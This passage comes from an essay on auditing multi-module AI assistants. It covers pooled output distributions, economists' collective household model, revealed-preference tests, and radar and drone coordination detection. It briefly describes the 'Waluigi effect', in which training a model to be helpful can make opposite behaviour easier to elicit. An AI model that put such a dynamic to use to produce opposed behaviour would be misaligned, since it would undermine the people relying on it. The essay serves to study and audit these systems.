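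One can construct such pairs by multiplying one component by a list of positive numbers, dividing the other by the same list, and rescaling each to sum to one. The two changes cancel in the pool. Starting from two copies of P, the list (2, 1, 1) produces the first pair and (1, 1, 4) the second. If the weights are unequal, one first raises each number in the list to the power 1/β₁ for the first component and 1/β₂ for the second. Any list of positive numbers works, so there are infinitely many pairs. In this example, the two components have four unknown probabilities in total, but P provides only two constraints. With n components and k outcomes, there are n(k − 1) unknowns and k − 1 constraints.

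Observing the system in more contexts doesn't solve this by itself, because the recipe can be applied separately in each one. The observer also needs some reason to think that what a component is like in one context limits what it can be like in another.

If the weights and all the components but one are known, and the missing component's weight is positive, the formula determines the missing distribution. In the example, squaring each entry of P, dividing by the corresponding entry of A and rescaling recovers B. Theorem 12 needs at least two free components because one of them must balance the sum, which leaves only the others free to vary.

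Under this rule, the output does not reveal how many components the system has. Lee and colleagues also show that any component can be replaced by several subcomponents that pool to it and share its weight, without changing the system's distribution. An assistant with two modules can therefore have the same output probabilities as one with two hundred.

Zero probabilities are an exception, because if any component with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the system does too. So if the system sometimes produces an outcome, every component with positive weight must give it positive probability. But the softmax function gives every outcome a positive probability, so an observer learns nothing from this about ordinary language models.

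### Requiring every component to gain

Perhaps most of these decompositions are unreasonable. One could require that each component do better by its own lights as part of the system than alone, much as economists assume that people join partnerships that benefit them. Lee and colleagues measure a component's gain as

Δᵢ = (average of log Pᵢ when outcomes follow P) − (average of log Pᵢ when outcomes follow Pᵢ).

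A positive value means that the pool produces outcomes that the component rates more highly, on average, than those it would produce by itself.

An observer who trusted the requirement would reject both pairs, because all four components in the table lose: A by about 0.23, B by 0.003, C by 0.20 and D by 0.30.

With only two outcomes, the requirement that no component loses from pooling rules out everything except identical components. If component i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the component's gain is (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)). A component therefore gains only if the pool gives a higher probability than the component does to the outcome that the component rates more likely. When two components differ, the pool's probability always lies between theirs. If both rate the same outcome more likely, the one with the more extreme probability loses, and if they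 rate different outcomes more likely, both lose.

Linear pooling makes at least one component worse off unless all the components are identical, regardless of the number of outcomes. Lee and colleagues prove this by showing that the weighted sum of the gains is negative, because averaging distributions spreads probability more widely than the components do on average.

Under logarithmic pooling with three or more outcomes, every component can gain. The proof uses components that share a favourite outcome but have different second choices. For example, two equally weighted components might assign probabilities (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1). Each gives the other's second choice a probability of only 0.001, so the pool is about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011). The shared favourite becomes more likely, and each component gains about 0.13.

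But the same pool has other decompositions in which both components gain. Multiplying the first component by (1, 1, 2) and dividing the second by the same list gives, after rescaling, about (0.898, 0.100, 0.002) and (0.946, 0.001, 0.053), with gains of about 0.14 and 0.05. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a fixed pool, a component's gain varies continuously with its distribution. They do not claim that the decomposition is unique, and their result implies that it is not when every component strictly gains, because the same method with a list of unequal numbers close enough to (1, 1, 1) gives another decomposition in which every component still gains.

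So the requirement lets us test the model in some cases without identifying the components. For example, a system that gives all its outcomes equal probability can't be a pool from which any component strictly gains.

The requirement also may not suit AI systems. Unlike a person in a partnership, a module can't leave if the arrangement harms it, and an engineer may add a module precisely to restrain the others. Whether a system meets the requirement also depends on how finely it is divided. Lee and colleagues prove that a component can gain while a subcomponent inside it loses, with the output unchanged. So an auditor who finds that two modules benefit can't conclude that everything inside them does too.

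### Mathematical components and real parts

These theorems concern distributions that could have produced the output, but these distributions may not exist as parts of the network. Lee and colleagues say their components need not be interpretable by humans or correspond to a specific circuit or persona in a trained model.

The same caution applies to the paper's analysis of the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a language model to be helpful, say, can make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. The analysis assumes a decomposition and increases the weight of a benevolent component, "Luigi", while keeping the system's overall distribution close to the original. If the increase is large enough relative to the permitted change in the distribution, and no component aligned with Luigi loses weight, then some component opposed to Luigi must gain weight.

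Whether a system has opposed components depends on how it is decomposed. Under the paper's definition, two components are opposed if their log-probabilities have a negative covariance under P. For the assistant above, this covariance is about −0.17 for C and D, so they are opposed, and about +0.01 for A and B, so they are not. Both pairs produce exactly the same output, so we cannot tell from the output whether the assistant contains opposed components.

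## What do a shared budget and efficient bargaining make it possible to infer?

An observer can learn much more about the assistant's modules if the modules share one budget and the bill lists the assistant's spending on each tool. Economists have studied this situation in households since Pierre-André Chiappori introduced the collective model in 1988. The model assumes that household members have separate utility functions, share one income and make Pareto-efficient decisions. The economist sees prices, income and the household's total purchases, but not who consumed what. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, review what can be inferred from these totals about groups of any size.

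### From a household to an assistant

Suppose the assistant's bill lists three tools. Workers matter only to the speed module (module A), checks matter only to the accuracy module (module B), and both modules use web searches. The bill shows how many searches the assistant ran, but not which module asked for them.

In the collective model, the assistant's purchases solve the weighted-sum problem from the first section, where module A's decision weight μ may vary:

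maximise μ(p, z) × U_A + (1 − μ(p, z)) × U_B, subject to total spending = budget.

U_A and U_B are the modules' objectives, and p is the list of tool prices. The distribution factors z are variables that shift the decision weights without changing the objectives or the budget. The observer knows p, z, the budget and the total purchases, but not the objectives or how μ depends on p and z.

| Household | Assistant | What the model requires |
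|---|---|---|
| Income | Token budget | One limit binds both modules |
| Market prices | Tokens charged per use of a tool | Prices vary, and the observer sees them |
| Exclusive good, such as one person's clothing | Module-specific tool | Only one module's objective depends on it |
| Distribution factor, such as divorce law | Priority setting | It shifts the weights and nothing else |
| Pareto-efficient decisions | Efficient allocation of tokens | No other affordable allocation would help one module without hurting the other |

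This translation is an analogy, and whether it fits a particular assistant depends on the assistant's design. For example, if parallel workers also catch errors, they serve both modules' objectives and are not exclusive to either. A priority setting that also rewrites a module's prompt may change that module's objective, and if it does, it isn't a distribution factor. Efficiency is the most demanding requirement. Chiappori and Ekeland consider it most suitable for long-term relationships between people who know each other well, and modules whose budgets are hidden from each other, or that work against each other, may well violate it.

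The assistant's spending on Monday and Tuesday, described in the first section, violated GARP and so could not come from a single objective, but the model easily explains it. If workers matter only to module A and checks only to module B, then module A received 8,000 of the 10,000 tokens on Monday and 2,000 on Tuesday. Both divisions are efficient, because neither module could have gained unless the other received fewer tokens.

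### Shares of the budget

Suppose each purchase benefits only one module. Any efficient outcome then looks as if the modules had first divided the budget and each had then spent its part in the way that best served its own objective. Economists call this division the sharing rule. It exists because if module A could have done better with the tokens it used, the assistant could have switched to that better use without making module B worse off, so the original outcome would not have been efficient. The description holds even if the assistant doesn't follow these two steps internally.

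Shares are easier to interpret than decision weights, because a weight depends on the scale of the objectives. Suppose modules A and B each have an objective that is a weighted average of the logarithms of the quantities the module uses. Equal decision weights then give each module half of the budget. If an analyst doubles module A's objective, its ranking of outcomes stays the same and its share is still half, but its decision weight must fall to one third to produce the same purchases. Chiappori and Ekeland therefore warn against comparing the weights of different members, although a rise in one member's weight relative to another's does show that the member's position has improved.

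Some purchases benefit both modules, such as a search whose results go into a memory that both read. Economists call these public goods, and call purchases that benefit only one module private goods. If the assistant buys both kinds, the sharing rule describes how the modules divide the budget left after the public purchases.

### Testing the model with price changes

Economists summarise how a buyer responds to prices in the Slutsky matrix. For tools i and j, its entry is

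S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j × ∂x_i/∂y,

where x_i is the quantity of tool i and y is the budget. This is the change in purchases of tool i when tool j becomes slightly more expensive and the budget rises just enough to keep the old purchases affordable. For a single maximiser, the matrix is symmetric, so a rise in the price of checks affects the number of workers exactly as much as the same rise in the price of workers affects the number of checks. The matrix is also negative semidefinite, which implies, among other things, that the buyer never responds to this kind of price rise by buying more of the tool that became more expensive.

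With two modules, a price change has an additional effect. It changes what the assistant can afford, as it would for a single maximiser, but it may also change the decision weight. In 1998, Martin Browning and Chiappori showed that the matrix computed from a couple's total purchases, often called the pseudo-Slutsky matrix, must therefore have the form

S = Σ + u vᵀ.

The pseudo-Slutsky matrix of a two-member group is the sum of a symmetric negative semidefinite matrix, Σ, and a rank-one matrix, u vᵀ. Σ describes how purchases would respond to price changes if the decision weight stayed fixed. The entry u_i is the change in purchases of tool i as the weight moves towards module A, and v_j is the effect of tool j's price on that weight. The entry of u vᵀ for tools i and j is u_i × v_j, so every column is a multiple of u, which is why the matrix has rank one. A shift in the weight therefore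 changes purchases in the same proportions, whichever prices caused it. In a system with H components, the weights can shift in H − 1 independent ways, so the added matrix has rank at most H − 1.

An analyst can test this without knowing Σ, u or v. Subtracting the transpose of S from S removes the symmetric part and leaves a matrix whose rank is zero for a single maximiser, at most 2 for two modules, and at most 2(H − 1) for H components. The rank of such a difference is always even, and the budget constraint keeps it below the number of tools. The rank alone can therefore contradict a two-module model only if the assistant's bill lists at least five tools. With three or four tools, a contradiction has to come from Σ failing to be negative semidefinite. When there are at least as many components as tools, the model rules out only what the budget constraint already rules out.

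Household data support the model. Several studies that Chiappori and Ekeland review strongly reject a symmetric Slutsky matrix for households of more than one person but not for people living alone. For couples, the studies don't reject the rank-one condition. In *Characterizing Group Behavior*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2005) prove that the condition is also sufficient near any given set of prices, apart from some technical requirements. If smooth total purchases satisfy it, an efficient group of that size could have made them, so these totals alone can't provide any further test of efficiency near those prices.

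The rank also gives a minimum number of components, which the output probabilities in the previous section could not provide. If the difference between S and its transpose has rank 4, an efficient system must have at least three components. It may have more, because purchases that fit a three-component model also fit a four-component one. Two components with identical objectives count as one, and a system whose decision weights never respond to prices also counts as a single component.

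A shared goal can hide components in the same way. Chiappori and Ekeland discuss Gary Becker's model of a household that uses its purchases to produce a single good at home and then divides it among the members. The household's purchases look like those of one person, whatever its size, because every member wants it to produce as much of the good as possible. Similarly, if ten modules have the sole objective of raising the same score for the final answer, their combined resource use will look like that of one module.

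Distribution factors allow a further test, because in a two-module system they can only change the one decision weight, so they must all change purchases in the same proportions. Suppose a priority setting raises spending on workers by 600 tokens and lowers spending on checks by 400. If the customer's subscription tier is also a distribution factor, it must change the two in the ratio of 3 to −2. If the tier raises both, either it affects something other than the decision weight or another assumption of the model is wrong.

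### Testing the model with a finite record

To compute the matrix S, an analyst must know how purchases respond to small price changes, which usually means fitting a smooth curve to the record. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) avoids fitting a curve by developing revealed-preference tests that use only the observed prices and total purchases. *An Afriat Theorem for the Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2008) notes that purchases can contradict the general two-member model only if the record covers at least three goods and three observations.

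If there are only two tools, an analyst can suppose that each matters to a different module. Any purchases that use up the budget are then efficient. If there are only two observations, the analyst can suppose that module A alone made the first choice and module B alone made the second, and give each module an objective that fits its one choice.

Three tools and three days can be enough to contradict the model. Prices here are in thousands of tokens, and the budget is 10 each day:

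| | One worker | One check | One search | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 workers |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 checks |
| Wednesday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 searches |

On Monday, the assistant could have made both of the other days' choices using 5,000 tokens, with 5,000 left over. Suppose each module did at least as well on one of those days as on Monday, though not necessarily on the same day. Assuming that extra tools do no harm, combining the two choices on Monday would then have served each module at least as well as Monday's actual choice, with tokens to spare. Monday's choice would therefore be inefficient.

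If the choices are efficient, then on each day at least one module must do strictly better than it does on either of the other two days. There are three days and only two modules, so one module would have to do this twice, for example on Monday and Tuesday. That is impossible, because it would have to do better on each of those days than on the other. So no two fixed objectives can explain this record, though three could, because each of three modules might have made one of the choices.

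Cherchye and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test, the collective axiom of revealed preference (CARP). Whenever the assistant could have afforded another day's purchases, the analyst must suppose that at least one module preferred what the assistant actually bought. The analyst then looks for a way to assign these preferences to the modules so that no affordable purchase would have made one module better off without making the other worse off. This search may involve many possible assignments, and Cherchye and colleagues use integer programming for it, whereas linear programming is enough for GARP.

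CARP is an exact test if the analyst allows the modules' objectives to have increasing returns, so that a second check might add more than the first. If the analyst instead assumes diminishing returns, a record can pass CARP and still contradict the model. By Afriat's theorem, assuming diminishing returns makes no difference for a single maximiser.

### Why a module-specific tool helps

Even if the assistant passes every test, its totals usually fit many pairs of objectives. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, a manuscript whose final version appeared in 2009, prove that the general model is not identified. They show this by constructing alternative objectives. Suppose all purchases are public and more of any tool improves both objectives. Replace the modules' objectives with

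V_A = U_A − 0.1 U_B and V_B = U_B − 0.1 U_A.

If a different purchase could improve both V_A and V_B, it would also improve the original objectives U_A and U_B, because U_A equals (V_A + 0.1 V_B)/0.99 and U_B has a matching formula. So a purchase that was efficient for the original objectives is also efficient for the new ones. If the subtracted amounts are small enough, the new objectives still rise with every tool. An observer therefore can't tell whether module A is indifferent to module B's objective or slightly opposed to it.

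An exclusive good rules out this substitution. If checks don't matter to module A, its objective can't include −0.1 U_B, because U_B depends on checks. Chiappori and Ekeland prove that if each member has an exclusive good and all other goods are public, the total purchases generically identify every member's objective, up to increasing transformations. The purchases also identify the decision weights once the analyst has chosen a scale for each objective.

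The 2011 review gives the weaker requirement that each member has at least one good it does not consume. The two conditions are the same for our two modules, because a tool that module B does not use is exclusive to module A. With three modules they differ, because a tool that only A and B use meets the weaker requirement for C but is not exclusive to any module. If all goods are public and only one member has a good that it does not consume, the totals still generically identify that member's objective.

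### Two modules and two observations

A distribution factor makes the inference simple enough to do by hand. Suppose searches are private and each module divides its share of the budget in fixed proportions. Module A spends a fraction a of its share on workers, module B spends a fraction b of its share on checks, and both spend the rest on searches. These fractions describe the relative weights in each module's objective. Module A's objective, for example, could be a × log(workers) + (1 − a) × log(searches).

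If module A's share of the budget is r, workers and checks take up these fractions of the assistant's total spending:

s₁ = a r and s₂ = b(1 − r).

So r = s₁/a and 1 − r = s₂/b. Adding these removes the unknown share:

s₁/a + s₂/b = 1.

One observation can't determine a and b. Suppose the assistant spends 30 per cent of its budget on workers and 20 per cent on checks. These figures fit a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and an equal split of the budget, but they also fit a = b = 0.5 with module A receiving 60 per cent. Changing the tools' prices would not help if r stayed the same, because each module would keep spending the same fractions.

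Now the engineer raises the priority of speed. Workers take 45 per cent of the budget and checks take 10 per cent, which gives two equations:

0.30/a + 0.20/b = 1
0.45/a + 0.10/b = 1

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives 0.60/a = 1, so a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Module A's share rose from 0.5 to 0.75. The observer has inferred both modules' spending patterns and the division of the budget without seeing which module ran each search.

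A third observation would test the model. If another setting reduced spending on workers to 15 per cent, checks would have to take 30 per cent. If they took 25 per cent instead, at least one assumption would be wrong.

The result also depends on how far the setting moves the shares. Suppose it had raised module A's share only from 0.5 to 0.55. The correct second observation would then be 33 per cent for workers and 18 per cent for checks. If the observer misread the 18 as 19, the equations would give a = 0.9 instead of 0.6. The two fractions are still identified, but the observer needs very precise measurements to estimate them.

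The setting must also have no effect on the objectives. If raising the priority of speed changed module A's prompt, the original two observations could also come from b = 0.5 and a value of a that rose from 0.5 to about 0.56. Two observations aren't enough to detect this error, because the fixed-fraction model fits both perfectly.

### What remains without fixed fractions

The inference in this example depends partly on the assumption that modules spend fixed fractions. Chiappori and Ekeland warn that a formula chosen for convenience can make a model appear identified when very different models would fit equally well. But without assuming fixed fractions, an observer can still learn how the modules' shares change.

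Suppose tool prices stay fixed, and the observer makes two small changes to the assistant separately:

| Change | Spending on workers | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more tokens in the budget | +300 | +200 |
| Priority of speed raised by one step | +600 | −400 |

Module A's spending on workers depends on the budget and the priority setting only through module A's share. The priority change raised this spending by twice as much as the larger budget did, so it must have given module A about twice as many additional tokens. By the same reasoning, the priority change took twice as many tokens from module B as the larger budget gave module B. Every token that module A gained from the priority change came from module B. The modules must therefore have split the larger budget's additional 1,000 tokens equally, and the priority change must have moved 1,000 tokens from module B to module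 A.

This works because spending on each exclusive tool indicates one module's share. Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix introduced the method in 2002 in a study of how couples divide their time between work and leisure. They used divorce law and the ratio of men to women as distribution factors, and found that conditions more favourable to women reduced women's working hours and increased men's. If the assistant's modules both use several other tools, the observer can also work out how each module's spending on those tools responds to its share.

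The observer still can't learn the size of each share, because the modules might divide the searches differently:

| Tokens at the original setting | A's workers | A's searches | B's checks | B's searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Second account | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Both accounts predict the same token use. In the second, module A receives 4,000 tokens instead of 5,000, but its objective is calculated as if it already had another 1,000 tokens' worth of searches. Module B receives 1,000 more tokens, but the first 1,000 tokens' worth of its searches add nothing to its objective. Both modules therefore use the same workers and checks as in the first account, at every setting where they have enough tokens to do so. The earlier calculation gave only one answer because it relied on the fixed-fraction assumption, which the second account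 breaks.

When search prices vary as well, the difference between two such accounts can depend on those prices, but not on the prices of workers and checks. Chiappori and Ekeland show that this ambiguity doesn't affect conclusions about who gains or loses. For each member, the totals generically identify which of any two combinations of prices, income and distribution factors leaves that member better off, given how the group divides its income under each. An auditor could therefore learn that a new tariff would leave module B worse off, even without knowing how many searches module B runs. But this ranking would not be enough to predict what module B would buy in another system, because it combines the module's objective with the way the present system divides its budget.

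All these results assume the observer knows exactly how total purchases depend on prices. With a finite record of prices and purchases, revealed-preference methods give a range of objectives and decision weights that fit the data.

### What "generically" excludes

A result holds generically if it can fail only in special cases that almost any small change would remove. For example, two straight lines in a plane generically cross. They don't cross if they are parallel, but tilting one slightly makes them cross.

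For two members with exclusive goods and all other goods public, Chiappori and Ekeland give the exception as an equation:

∂²/∂X₁∂X₂ [log μ − log(1 − μ)] = 0.

X₁ and X₂ are the quantities of the two exclusive goods, and μ is the decision weight at the prices that lead the group to buy those quantities. Under the equation, the effect of one exclusive good on the logarithm of μ/(1 − μ) never depends on the quantity of the other. The authors consider it extremely unlikely that a real household would satisfy this exactly.

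This reassurance doesn't carry over well to software, because a constant decision weight satisfies the equation and engineers often choose constants. If someone configures the assistant to weight speed at 0.6 and accuracy at 0.4 whatever the prices, it behaves as a single maximiser. Chiappori and Ekeland note that the members' preferences are then not identifiable, because a single objective can be divided into a sum in infinitely many ways. In the worked example, changing the priority setting avoids this problem because it changes the weight.

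An analyst also cannot safely substitute the single fitted objective for the modules' own objectives. Economists have constructed example economies in which a reform raises the utility of the fitted "representative consumer" but makes every actual person worse off.

### What the totals leave untestable

Total purchases may not reveal whether a tool benefits one module or both. Chiappori and Ekeland prove that if smooth totals satisfy the rank condition near some set of prices, they fit both a group in which all consumption is private and one in which all consumption is public. Unless an auditor knows something else, such as which tools are exclusive, they can't tell from the assistant's bill whether module A gains anything from searches that module B requests.

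With a finite record, the answer depends on what the analyst assumes about returns. Cherchye and colleagues find that CARP is the correct test for all three models (all-private, all-public and general) if the objectives may have increasing returns. If the analyst assumes diminishing returns, each model has a different test, so some records could distinguish between them. This is consistent with the result for smooth totals, which was proved only for small changes around a given set of prices. Those who proved it suspected that it would not hold more widely.

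The totals also can't show whether the group uses its purchases to produce something else internally, unless the analyst limits how many things it can produce. In the general model, a finite record can't show whether one member's consumption harms another, so an auditor looking for conflict can't tell from the bill whether the modules' tool use helps or hinders each other. If all consumption is public, however, some records can be explained only if one of the members would rather have less of some good. An auditor who knows that both modules receive the results of every tool can therefore sometimes find evidence of conflict in the bill.

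## What is gained by recording each component's own choices?

Many multi-agent systems keep logs that show which component made each purchase. If the assistant's log lists the workers, checks and searches that each module bought, the observer no longer has to infer from the totals which module used what. The observer then needs neither a module-specific tool nor a priority setting, and two tools and two days can be enough to contradict the model. The fullest application of this idea to machines is a series of electronic warfare papers on groups of radars and drones.

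### Radars, drones and a changing constraint

Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, take the position of a target that several radars are tracking. The target varies its manoeuvres, and each radar adjusts its signal in response, within a limit on the group's total power. The target's task is to determine whether the radars divide the power Pareto-efficiently and, if so, each radar's objective.

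*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reverses the roles, so that the analyst is a radar and the agents are drones that pursue their own flight objectives while jointly limiting how precisely the radar can track them. The paper suggests using the same method for base stations that share radio spectrum, teams of vehicles and electricity generators, but simulates only the drones.

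On each occasion t the analyst sends a probe (a manoeuvre or a radar signal), which works like a list of prices p_t. Agent i responds with a list of quantities xⁱ_t. If there are M agents, the shared budget is

p_t·(x¹_t + … + xᴹ_t) ≤ 1,

where the 1 is only a choice of units. Each agent's objective Uⁱ depends on its own response and nothing else. For the assistant, p_t would be the token prices of the tools, and xⁱ_t would be the tools that module i bought.

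The drone version of this budget looks doubtful. Its derivation requires that larger manoeuvres let the radar track a drone more precisely, but in the standard tracking model the paper uses, a target that moves more unpredictably is harder to track. The test doesn't depend on where the budget comes from.

### The test and the rebuilt objectives

The recorded responses are consistent with an efficient group if there are numbers uⁱ_t and λⁱ_t, with every λⁱ_t above zero, such that

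uⁱ_s − uⁱ_t ≤ λⁱ_t p_t·(xⁱ_s − xⁱ_t)

for every agent i and every pair of occasions s and t. (The superscript labels the agent and is not a power.) The inequalities have the same form as Afriat's, with uⁱ_t again the utility reached and λⁱ_t the value of a little more budget. For three agents and ten occasions, the linear programme has 300 inequalities and 60 unknowns.

The assistant's spending on Monday and Tuesday provides a small example. Suppose the log shows that module A bought all the workers and module B all the checks. Module A bought four workers on Monday at 2,000 tokens each, and two on Tuesday at 1,000 each. With prices in thousands of tokens, its inequalities are

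u_Tue − u_Mon ≤ −4λ_Mon
u_Mon − u_Tue ≤ 2λ_Tue.

The values u_Mon = 8, u_Tue = 3, λ_Mon = 1 and λ_Tue = 3 satisfy both. Module B's purchases are the mirror image, so the same numbers work for it with the days swapped. The record therefore passes, although the assistant's totals violate GARP.

Any solution also provides an objective for each agent:

Uⁱ(x) = the smallest, over all occasions t, of uⁱ_t + λⁱ_t p_t·(x − xⁱ_t).

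Each occasion contributes a flat, sloping surface whose height at that day's response is the utility reached, and the rebuilt objective is the lowest surface at each point. For module A, with w workers and c checks, the solution above gives

U_A = the smaller of 2w + c and 3w + 6c − 3.

At Monday's prices, four workers cost 8,000 tokens and score 8, and no other purchase at that cost scores more. Three workers and two checks cost the same and also score 8. The rebuilt objective rates both purchases equally, while an objective that counted only workers would rate the four workers higher. Both objectives fit the log, because a module that never buys checks may have an objective that gives them no value, or the checks may be too expensive.

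The rebuilt utilities are therefore not unique, as Snow and Krishnamurthy note. The two objectives here rank the same purchases differently, so one is not just an increasing transformation of the other. An analyst can still predict responses to new prices by maximising the weighted sum of a rebuilt set of objectives under the new budget. If the weights are unknown, the analyst gets a range of predicted responses.

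### A separate test for each agent

The uⁱ, λⁱ and xⁱ in each inequality all belong to the same agent, so module A's inequalities don't include module B's purchases. They don't include the shared budget either. Testing the group therefore means running Afriat's test on each agent separately, using the amount that agent spent as its budget.

This reading of the formula conflicts with one proposed use of the test. Snow and Krishnamurthy write that the test lets an analyst determine whether drones are coordinating or whether independent policies could explain their responses. But the test cannot distinguish one shared budget from separate budgets at the same prices. Their earlier paper, *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023), describes a radar that works in isolation as maximising its own objective under its own limit, p_t·x ≤ 1. Several such radars facing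 the same prices would pass the test for coordination without exchanging a signal.

This happens because coordination is defined as Pareto efficiency. When each module's purchases benefit only that module, the outcome is efficient for the total spent as long as each module makes the best use of its own tokens, regardless of how it got them.

Efficiency would require more if one module's purchases also affected the other's objective. The model rules this out by assumption, and the log may not show whether the assumption is true. It can record which module requested a search without recording which modules benefited from the results. (The inequalities for equilibrium play that Krishnamurthy describes, by contrast, contain a sum over all the agents.)

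A log can still contain evidence of a shared budget that the inequalities don't capture. Between Monday and Tuesday, one module's token use rose by 6,000 and the other's fell by 6,000, so the total stayed the same. A single limit on both modules would explain this, but so would two separate limits that an engineer changed in opposite directions.

A less complete record does link the agents. In the 2022 paper, the target measures the radars' total output but only a lower bound on each radar's response. Snow and colleagues have to fill in the missing amounts so that they add up to the total, and any amount they assign to one radar is unavailable to the others. Like CARP, their test needs integer programming. A full record leaves no amounts to fill in, which removes the only link between the agents.

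### Whether the decision weights are fixed

The papers differ on whether the decision weights can change from one occasion to the next. Snow and colleagues, who take their theorem from work on households, let them change. The 2025 paper states its theorem with one fixed set of weights but refers to the 2022 paper for the proof.

Fixed weights would impose a further condition. Let ν_t be the value to the whole group of a little more budget on occasion t, measured by its weighted sum of utilities. An efficient group with a fixed weight μⁱ for agent i spends until more budget for any agent that is still buying adds the same amount, ν_t, to that sum. This requires

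λⁱ_t = ν_t / μⁱ.

The ratio between two agents' values of λ would then be the same on every occasion. The published inequalities don't require this, and the assistant's log shows that the ratio can change. Module A's two inequalities imply that λ_Tue is at least twice λ_Mon, while Module B's imply that it is at most half of λ_Mon. Each module passes its own test, but no fixed weights can explain both modules' choices.

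The inequalities therefore support the version with varying weights. For any solution, weights proportional to 1/λⁱ_t make the recorded responses optimal. In the numerical solution above, module A's weight is 0.75 on Monday and 0.25 on Tuesday.

The scale of each agent's objective is arbitrary, as with households, so weights can't be compared between agents. This is a problem for Snow and Krishnamurthy's suggestion that estimated weights could reveal which agents lead the group. Changes in the weights over time are more informative. The ratio of A's weight to B's must have fallen at least fourfold between Monday and Tuesday, whatever concave objectives the modules have.

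To test for fixed weights, an analyst can rescale the objectives so that all agents have the same λ_t on each occasion, and the test is still a linear programme. The group's totals must then satisfy GARP, as for any group with fixed weights. Passing this stronger test would not establish a shared budget, because two modules with constant separate allowances would also pass if their objectives were weighted averages of logarithms.

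### Allowing for noise

Measurement errors can make an efficient group fail the exact test, so Snow and Krishnamurthy measure how far a record is from passing. Their score is the smallest number r, zero or above, for which the inequalities have a solution after λⁱ_t r is added to each right-hand side. It is in the same units as the budget. The whole assistant, tested as one agent on Monday and Tuesday, would score 2,000 tokens, while the two modules tested separately score zero. Because each inequality involves only one agent, a group's score is the highest score of any member.

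The detector compares this score with what noise alone could produce. Let eⁱ_t be the error in measuring agent i's response on occasion t, and let Ψ be the largest value of p_t·(eⁱ_t − eⁱ_s) over all agents and pairs of different occasions. If the true responses are efficient, the score can't exceed Ψ, because adding Ψ to the right-hand sides is enough to offset the errors. Since the actual errors are unknown, the analyst simulates errors many times and rejects efficiency if the fraction of simulated Ψ values above the score is less than a threshold γ.

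With γ = 0.05, the detector wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of efficient groups, provided that the analyst has the right noise distribution. The theorem does not limit how often an inefficient group passes, which is the error that matters most to an analyst worried about mistaking unrelated agents for a coordinated group. Snow and Krishnamurthy also prove that their score gives the lowest false-alarm rate among all scores between it and Ψ. This is a modest form of optimality, because a detector that accepted every group would also have no false alarms.

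Noise distorts the rebuilt objectives too. The simple approach uses the numbers uⁱ_t and λⁱ_t that fit the noisy record with the smallest r. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, propose a more cautious approach. They consider every probability distribution over possible records within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed record. This distance is roughly how far the responses must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They then choose the numbers whose worst expected score across these distributions is best.

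Since there are infinitely many possible records, the algorithm works with a growing list of them. In each round, it finds the record that most violates the current solution, adds it to the list and solves again. It stops when the largest violation is small enough. The guaranteed limit on the number of rounds is of little practical use, since it is of the order of 11³² for three agents, five occasions and a tolerance of 0.1. In the simulations, the algorithm needed about ten rounds on average.

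This procedure minimises the worst expected score, but no theorem in the papers bounds how far the rebuilt objectives are from the true ones. The evidence that the objectives are rebuilt more accurately comes from simulations.

### What the simulations tested

Snow and colleagues simulated three radars over ten occasions, with two quantities in each response. The efficient group passed the test for coordination. The researchers then replaced the responses with independent random numbers in 100 trials, and 5 of those records also passed.

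The 2025 paper tested the detector on three drones over ten occasions, with 500 simulated sets of errors per test and 300 repetitions. For efficient drones, the share of simulated values of Ψ above the score stayed at 1 at every noise level tested. For random responses, the share was lower but rose with the noise, so random behaviour became easier to mistake for coordination.

In both papers, the "uncoordinated" agents are random number generators. The simulations show that the method can usually distinguish optimisers from noise. Neither paper tests agents that optimise independently with separate budgets. By the formula, such agents would pass every time if the observations were exact.

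The theory also assumes concave objectives, but two of the three formulas used for the simulated objectives in both papers are not concave. One is the product of the two quantities, so doubling a drone's budget quadruples its best achievable utility. With these formulas, the weighted sum is greatest when one of the three drones gets the whole budget. If the solver found the true maximum, the simulated groups involved little of the compromise that the method is meant to detect.

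The robust estimator's simulations used three agents and five occasions, with results averaged over 100 runs. The error is the Hausdorff distance between the true and rebuilt sets of efficient responses. This is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

| | Average error, simple method | Average error, robust method | Worst-case error, simple method | Worst-case error, robust method |
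|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.901 | 0.462 |
| 2025 paper, noise variance 1 | 6.03 | 5.10 | 6.53 | 5.72 |

In 2024, Snow and Krishnamurthy nearly halved the worst-case error when all three true objectives were concave, but the average error rose slightly. In 2025, the robust method reduced the worst-case error by only 10 to 12 per cent across four noise levels, and it also reduced the average error by 13 to 16 per cent.

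The later errors are also large relative to the true quantities. Prices in the simulation were never below 0.1 and the budget was 1, so no true quantity could exceed 10, and most had to be much smaller. The errors changed little when the noise variance rose from 0.5 to 3, which suggests that something other than noise caused most of them. One possible cause is the mismatch between the true objectives and the rebuilt ones, which are always concave.

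All this evidence comes from simulations in which the analyst knows the agents in advance, can match each response to the agent that made it, and knows the prices exactly. An auditor of an AI system may lack these advantages. For a system built from separate agents, run records like those of *MeterRouter* could supply much of this information. The records would still need to cover occasions when relative prices differed, because at constant relative prices any purchases that use up a module's allowance pass Afriat's test.

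## Can objectives be recovered when the components' values are added together?

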